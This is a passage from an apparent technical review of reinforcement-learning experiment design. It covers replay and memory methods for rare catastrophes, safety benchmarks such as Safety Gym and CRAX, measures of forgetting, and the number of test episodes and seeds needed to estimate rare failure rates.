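|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Fixed | 10 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Random | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Random | 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Random | 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The LSTM and Fast and Forgetful Memory both succeeded every time with one corridor of random length, but only the LSTM could do the task with three corridors. A test of retention alone would not have shown this difference.

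Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that the LSTM's learned forgetting explains its success. A recurrent network without gates solved fewer of the tasks, and a GRU, which has fewer gates than an LSTM, adapted less well to new corridor lengths. These results support their explanation, although the networks differ in other ways.

The other task, Color-Cubes, is less informative about which memory is best. The agent has to find a cube of a given colour while other cubes jump to new positions. In the version with one cube, which needs no replacement, the LSTM succeeded in 52% of trials and the other three memories succeeded in all of them. In both harder versions, every agent scored zero. A comparison needs at least one difficulty level at which some agents succeed and others fail, and a short pilot experiment can find one.

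An experimenter can test a replay method in a similar way by changing the outcome of a remembered event several times during training. A method that only protects memories of old disasters should do well until the first change, while one that can also discard or correct those memories should recover after each change.

### Controls in published experiments

Researchers have tested the main methods in quite different ways. The table lists the most informative comparison for each method and a question that the comparison left open.

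| Method | Comparison | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritized replay | The same DQN with uniform sampling | Did agents later lose what they had learned? |
| Event tables | Uniform and prioritized replay | Did longer storage or guaranteed replay help? |
| Endpoint Replay | Equal and larger buffers, random past transitions, and versions with parts removed | Does it work when outcomes are highly random? |
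| Self-imitation | The same sampling with another loss | Which difference between the losses mattered? |
| Neural episodic control | A table of maxima, and prioritized replay | How much did unclipped rewards contribute? |
| Go-Explore without resets | A novelty bonus with the same position data | Can it handle random rewards? |
| Retrying old states | A buffer of twice the size, and a version that saves every retry | Do lucky retries mislead the agent? |
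| Intrinsic fear | Ordinary DQN | Would the penalty work without the memory? |

The Endpoint Replay study and Du and colleagues' study of retries had the most thorough controls, because both tested whether extra memory could explain the result. The intrinsic fear study had the weakest controls. None of these comparisons varied memory for successes and memory for disasters independently, so they can't show whether one kind interferes with the other.

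Published scores may also leave out failed attempts. *Rollout Cards* (2026) audited 50 popular software repositories for training and evaluating agents and found none that displayed failed, errored or skipped attempts beside the headline score. This matters for research on catastrophes because a simulator may stop working in exactly the situations the agent is supposed to avoid. Repeated training runs are also uncommon in some areas. *From Reasoning to Agentic* found them in 1 of 15 papers on reasoning and 9 of 27 papers on language-model agents and related systems.

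### A complete test protocol

The following experiment tests whether a reserve for disasters helps an agent that has not experienced a disaster for a long time. The agent moves through a grid with a long, safe path to the goal and a shorter path over a bridge that sometimes collapses. A few coins and a chest are near the start. The chest occasionally contains a large prize but is worth less than the goal on average.

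1. **State the prediction.** The researchers write down before training that the reserve will reduce collapses after a long absence. They also define a collapse, a success and the number of earlier steps to store.
2. **Build one agent.** They add both reserves to a DQN with room for 100,000 transitions, so that a switch can turn each reserve on or off.
3. **Train the four factorial versions.** These have a reserve for successes, for disasters, for both or for neither.
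4. **Train the controls.** One has random sequences of the same age in its reserves, one has an ordinary buffer of a million transitions, and one replays recent collapses more often without protecting them. Event tables serve as the closest earlier method. If the new method adds a penalty, another control receives the penalty alone.
5. **Tune on other grids.** Every version gets the same number of settings and runs. The researchers then fix the settings and use new seeds for the test.
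6. **Match the budgets.** All versions get equal numbers of environment steps and updates, the same rewards and the same collapse signals. They also share starting weights where possible, and a separate seed controls the environment's randomness. This way, two versions face the same luck until their actions differ.
7. **Run four phases.** The bridge is open for 500,000 steps, closed for a million and open again for 500,000. Then engineers repair it, which makes the short path the best one, and training continues for another 500,000 steps.
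8. **Keep every run.** The researchers record collapses, rewards and the chosen path separately for each phase, and report runs that diverged or stopped early.
9. **Repeat the test elsewhere.** They add the same reserves to another learning algorithm and run both on established games with sticky actions.

The prediction holds if the version with a reserve for disasters has fewer collapses in the third phase than both the ordinary version and the one with random sequences. If it beats only the ordinary version, old data helped but the choice of states did not. If the larger buffer does equally well, the reserve's benefit is saving memory. If the agent still avoids the bridge long after the repair, the reserve has prevented a disaster but made the agent slow to learn that the danger is gone.

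## Measuring returns, catastrophes and forgetting

The winner of the bridge experiment can depend on what the researchers measure. An agent that crosses the bridge and occasionally falls may earn more on average than one that always takes the long path. If the reward for a fall reflects how bad the fall is, the first agent is better. But designers often choose rewards to make learning easier rather than to measure harm, as when DQN clips every reward to between −1 and 1.

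An average is also unreliable when it depends on rare events. In the three-action task, Hazard's true mean is 0.97, but 37% of 100-episode tests contain no disaster. In those tests, Hazard averages 3 and looks better than Safe. One disaster lowers the average to 0.97, and three lower it to −3.09.

### Four outcome measures

Researchers therefore need to report catastrophes separately from rewards, and failures during training separately from those of the finished agent.

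| Measure | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Total catastrophes during training | The harm done while learning | An agent that never attempts the task scores well |
| Catastrophe rate of the final policy | How often the trained agent fails | It leaves out all earlier harm |
| Mean of the worst returns | How bad the bad episodes are | It depends on how many episodes count as "worst" |
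| Time from first success to reliable repetition | How fast the agent learns from a rare success | It leaves out how long the first success took |

To measure the final policy's catastrophe rate, researchers freeze the network and run new test episodes. Testing one saved version is not enough if the policy is still changing, as it was in the Pong experiment. Researchers can instead test several versions, such as ten, saved at intervals they chose in advance. Picking the safest version afterwards would make the method look better than it is.

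Conditional value at risk, the mean of the worst returns, comes from finance. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) applies it to repeated episodes of one policy and to separate training runs. Averaged over the worst 5% of episodes, Safe scores 2, Gamble 0 and Hazard −37.6. But if Hazard's catastrophes happened only once in 10,000 episodes, Hazard would score 2.6, higher than Safe, because nearly all of its worst 5% would be harmless. The measure therefore can't replace a count of catastrophes. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses conditional value at risk alongside a measure of how much training runs differ.

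The time to reliable repetition is a suitable measure for rare successes, such as picking up the first key in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Researchers could define "reliable" as success in at least 90 of 100 test episodes at three checkpoints in a row. The results have to include runs that never become reliable, for example by plotting the share of all runs that are reliable against the number of steps.

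The time of the first success matters too. Suppose agent A first succeeds after 1 million steps and becomes reliable 200,000 steps later, while agent B first succeeds after 200,000 steps and becomes reliable 600,000 steps later. Agent A learned faster from its success, but agent B became reliable sooner.

A method can improve one measure and worsen another. On the CarGoal1 task, Zhang and colleagues' dead-end detector had fewer violations than Recovery RL during training, but its final policy had violations in about twice as many test episodes.

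### How safety benchmarks score reward and cost

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of tasks in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. It has 18 environments with hazards, one for each combination of three robots, three tasks and two levels of danger. At each step, the environment gives a reward for progress and, separately, a cost of 1 if the robot did something unsafe.

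In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei propose three scores for these tasks: the final policy's average return, its average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. An agent whose average cost exceeds a set limit ranks below every agent that stays within it. Between two agents within the limit, one ranks higher if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other score.

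They prefer the cost rate to a count of broken limits because it includes everything unsafe that happened in training. They acknowledge that a run with wild swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one, and that a much longer run can have a low rate despite early harm.

The next table gives their results relative to PPO across the 18 environments, with three seeds each. Excess cost is the amount by which cost exceeds the limit.

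| Method | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO with an adaptive penalty | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO, a predecessor of PPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| TRPO with an adaptive penalty | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The methods with adaptive penalties rank higher because they exceeded the limit only slightly. Constrained Policy Optimization earned more than twice their return but exceeded the limit by much more.

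Later benchmarks also report reward and cost separately. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) reports reward relative to PPO's and cost relative to the limit, while *GUARD* (2023) reports reward, cost and cost rate relative to TRPO's.

A policy can stay within a limit on average cost and still cause rare catastrophes. If the limit is 25 per episode, a policy with a cost of 1,000 in 3 of 128 test episodes and no cost in the others passes with an average of 23.4. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) calls an episode unsafe if its cost exceeds the limit, but calls a policy safe if its expected cost is within the limit. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) also judges policies by expected cost, and notes that this does not establish safety in every state. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses a stricter limit of zero and reports a probability of safety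 as well as the average cost.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that runs on graphics processors and allows training up to 200 times as fast as comparable earlier benchmarks. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, and a policy counts as safe if its average cost stays below 25. No method was best in all 24 combinations of task and level. P3O, which raises its penalty when the agent breaks the limit, had the highest reward of any safe method in 8 combinations, but it was safe in only 71% of the 24. PPO with an adaptive penalty was safe in 96% and had the highest reward of any safe method in 2.

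They also measured excess cost during training for four of the methods. P3O learned fastest on average but exceeded the cost limit by the most. In a task where a humanoid robot has to run below a speed limit, three of the four methods broke the cost limit during training, which a table of final scores would not show because all four respected it at the end.

Safety Gym is no longer under development, and a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms marks the code as archived. Safety-Gymnasium, which Tomilin and colleagues describe as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, has largely replaced it. The latest release listed on Safety CLI's *Safety-gymnasium* page is from August 2023. Learning safely from camera images remains largely unsolved in CRAX.

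These benchmarks don't test retention directly. Their hazards stay in place throughout training, so, unlike in the gated bridge, the experimenter doesn't control how long an agent goes without meeting one.

### A direct test of forgetting

Researchers can test what an agent remembers about rare states by confronting it with the same ones throughout training. For the bridge, the test works as follows:

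1. Before the main experiment, the researchers train separate agents and save the state of the simulator a few seconds before each collapse. They also save similar moments when crossing was safe, and moments just before rare successes.
2. They remove the states from which even a good policy could not avoid the disaster or reach the success.
3. At regular checkpoints, they give the saved inputs to a frozen copy of the agent. They record its value estimates for the fatal action and the best safe action, and its probability of choosing the fatal one.
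4. They restore each saved state, let the frozen copy play on from there and count the disasters and successes.

The agent must never train on these states or on the test episodes. The states must also come from separate agents, because otherwise an agent with a reserve for disasters would have an advantage on the ones it had stored.

Value estimates can show that an agent is forgetting a danger before its behavior changes. Suppose the agent values waiting at 5 and stepping onto the bridge at −50, and the second estimate later rises to −15 and then to 2. The agent still waits every time, but the gap has shrunk from 55 to 3. Its estimates at the safe moments show whether it has forgotten the danger in particular or has raised its estimates for crossing everywhere. A penalty or danger detector also shifts the estimates, so researchers should compare each agent's gap with its own earlier gap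 and use the test episodes to compare methods.

An agent can only forget states it has learned to handle, so researchers should record which states it handles when the gate closes and later calculate what share of those it still handles. The number of states matters as well as the share. An agent that handles 80 of 100 states at first and 60 of those 80 later has retained 75%. One that handles 40 at first and 38 of those later has retained 95%, but it is still less safe on this set because it handles fewer states.

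A fixed set of old failures can miss new ones. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) tested simulated humanoid robots from every starting position that had led to a fall during training, newest first. For the median of five agents, this found a fall after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. But one of the five agents stayed upright from all of its old failure positions and still fell from others.

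The drawdown, the drop from an agent's best score so far to its current one, is a less direct sign of forgetting but is easier to measure. If a score rises to 100 and then falls to 70, the drawdown is 30. Chan and colleagues average the largest drawdowns within a run, and *Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019) uses this to detect runs that may have lost earlier behaviour. Drawdown can't detect the loss of a skill that the agent doesn't currently need. While the gate is closed, for example, the agent can forget that the bridge is dangerous without any change in its score.

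### How many test episodes a rare catastrophe requires

Suppose a policy completes n independent test episodes without a catastrophe. If its true catastrophe rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 100 episodes without a catastrophe, the true catastrophe rate could still be about 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without a catastrophe. If one catastrophe occurs in n episodes, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the same claim would take about 47,000 episodes.

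A policy has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate is one catastrophe per 20,000 episodes, it has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 episodes without one. At one per 100,000, the chance is 74%.

The calculation assumes that the researchers fix the number of episodes in advance. If they start again after every catastrophe, even a dangerous policy will eventually pass. The episodes must also be independent. Running a predictable policy 300 times on each of 100 layouts provides far less evidence than running it once on each of 30,000 new layouts.

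Comparing two policies takes a different calculation. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each policy needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

episodes. Telling 1% from 0.5% takes about 4,700 episodes per policy, enough for about 47 catastrophes from the worse policy and half as many from the better one. Telling 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 20,000 takes about 470,000 episodes per policy.

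### Why more episodes do not replace more seeds

Those 4,700 episodes compare only two trained policies. Another training run with a different seed might end differently, so the episodes don't show which method usually produces the safer policy.

Suppose one training run in five produces an agent that forgets about the bridge and then has a catastrophe in 5% of episodes, while the agents from the other four runs never have one. The method's average catastrophe rate is 1%. A million test episodes from a single run will measure that run's rate very precisely, but the result will be 0% four times out of five and about 5% otherwise.

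With k seeds and n test episodes per seed, the variance of the estimated average is

B/k + W/(kn)

where B is the variance between the runs' true rates and W is the average variance between episodes of the same run. More episodes shrink only the second term. In this example, 10 seeds with 100 episodes each give a standard error of 0.70 percentage points. Unlimited episodes would lower it only to 0.63, while 40 seeds with 100 episodes each would lower it to 0.35.

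The rule for clean episodes also applies to runs. If none of 10 runs forgets, the method might still forget in up to 26% of runs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives a similar calculation for success. When all 50 runs succeed in most of their test episodes, the 95% interval for the chance that a new run will too is 92.9% to 100%.

Tomilin and colleagues measured the effect of extra seeds by training every method with 20 seeds on their easiest tasks. With two seeds, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean score. This fell to ±40% with three seeds and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs had similar scores by chance.

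### Interquartile means and the runs they leave out

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined how comparisons based on few runs can mislead. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on the 26-game Atari benchmark that limits training to 100,000 steps. They then repeatedly drew small groups of these runs to see what a typical study might have reported.

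Most studies on this benchmark had used three or five runs, but median scores were still uncertain with 50. The algorithm DER may be better than OTR, although OTR had the higher published score. Small samples also biased the medians. For another algorithm, SPR, the expected median with 5 runs differed from the expected median with 100 runs by more than a third of SPR's lead over DrQ. Some studies had reported the best score during training instead of the final score, which changed results by more than the real differences between algorithms.

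Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean. It pools the runs from all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. To find its uncertainty, they use a bootstrap:

1. For each game, the program draws as many runs as the study had, at random and with replacement, so some runs appear more than once.
2. It calculates the interquartile mean of the drawn runs.
3. It repeats this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

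These intervals were accurate with 10 runs per game but too narrow with 3. The interquartile mean was much less uncertain than the median, so it could detect the same improvement with far fewer runs.

The interquartile mean measures typical performance well, but it can hide the runs that matter for catastrophes. Suppose 18 of 20 runs on one task score 100 and two collapse to 0. The mean is 90, but the interquartile mean is 100 because it drops the five lowest runs. The interquartile mean of a bootstrap resample falls below 100 only if the resample includes at least six collapsed runs, which happens about 1% of the time. The 95% bootstrap interval therefore runs from 100 to 100 and doesn't reveal the collapses either.

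Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs above each score, which would show the two collapses. Chan and colleagues' average of the worst runs would show them too, because the worst 10% of runs average 0. In Chan and colleagues' comparisons, the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

Even the standard deviation can hide failures. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 tasks. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of PPO runs failed, but a band of one standard deviation around the mean did not include them. They recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. That range would include the two collapses in the example but could miss a failure that affects 3% of runs. With 20 runs, researchers can show every score.

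### Searching for failures that random tests miss

The median humanoid agent in Uesato and colleagues' experiments fell about once in 110,000 episodes. It had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, and even a random test of 300,000 episodes would have had a 6.5% chance of producing no falls.

Learning from the agent's earlier versions, which fail more often, made the search faster. A network trains on the outcomes of past episodes to predict the probability of failure from the starting position and the stage of training. The search draws many random starting positions, tests the final agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails.

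The table shows the expected number of test episodes before the first failure, for the median of five agents.

| Task | Random testing | Search with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving without hitting a wall | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid standing without falling | 110,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

This search shows that an agent can fail but not how often it does, because it favours difficult starting positions. To estimate the failure rate, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew each starting position x in proportion to

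p(x) × √f(x)

where p(x) is its normal probability and f(x) is its predicted failure rate. The square root appears because the same starting position can lead to either outcome. An episode scores 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so its average squared score is f(x), not f(x)² as it would be if every start had a fixed outcome.

To estimate the humanoid's failure rate within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence, this method needed 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing. The method also helped choose between 50 saved versions of the agent. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 versions had never failed, so random testing could not rank them. The version chosen with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

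The weighted estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is inaccurate, as long as it never assigns zero risk to a position that can lead to failure. But if the predictor greatly underestimates the risk of some positions, a small test will often miss the failures they lead to, making the estimated failure rate too low.

The search works best when the final agent fails in ways that resemble its earlier failures. It is therefore well suited to finding forgotten disasters, but may be less suited to finding dangers in areas the agent reached only late in training. If the search finds nothing, the 3/n limit doesn't apply, because the episodes are not a random sample. To compare two memory methods, researchers should give both the same search budget and compare the weighted failure rates, since the predictor may work better for one agent than for the other.
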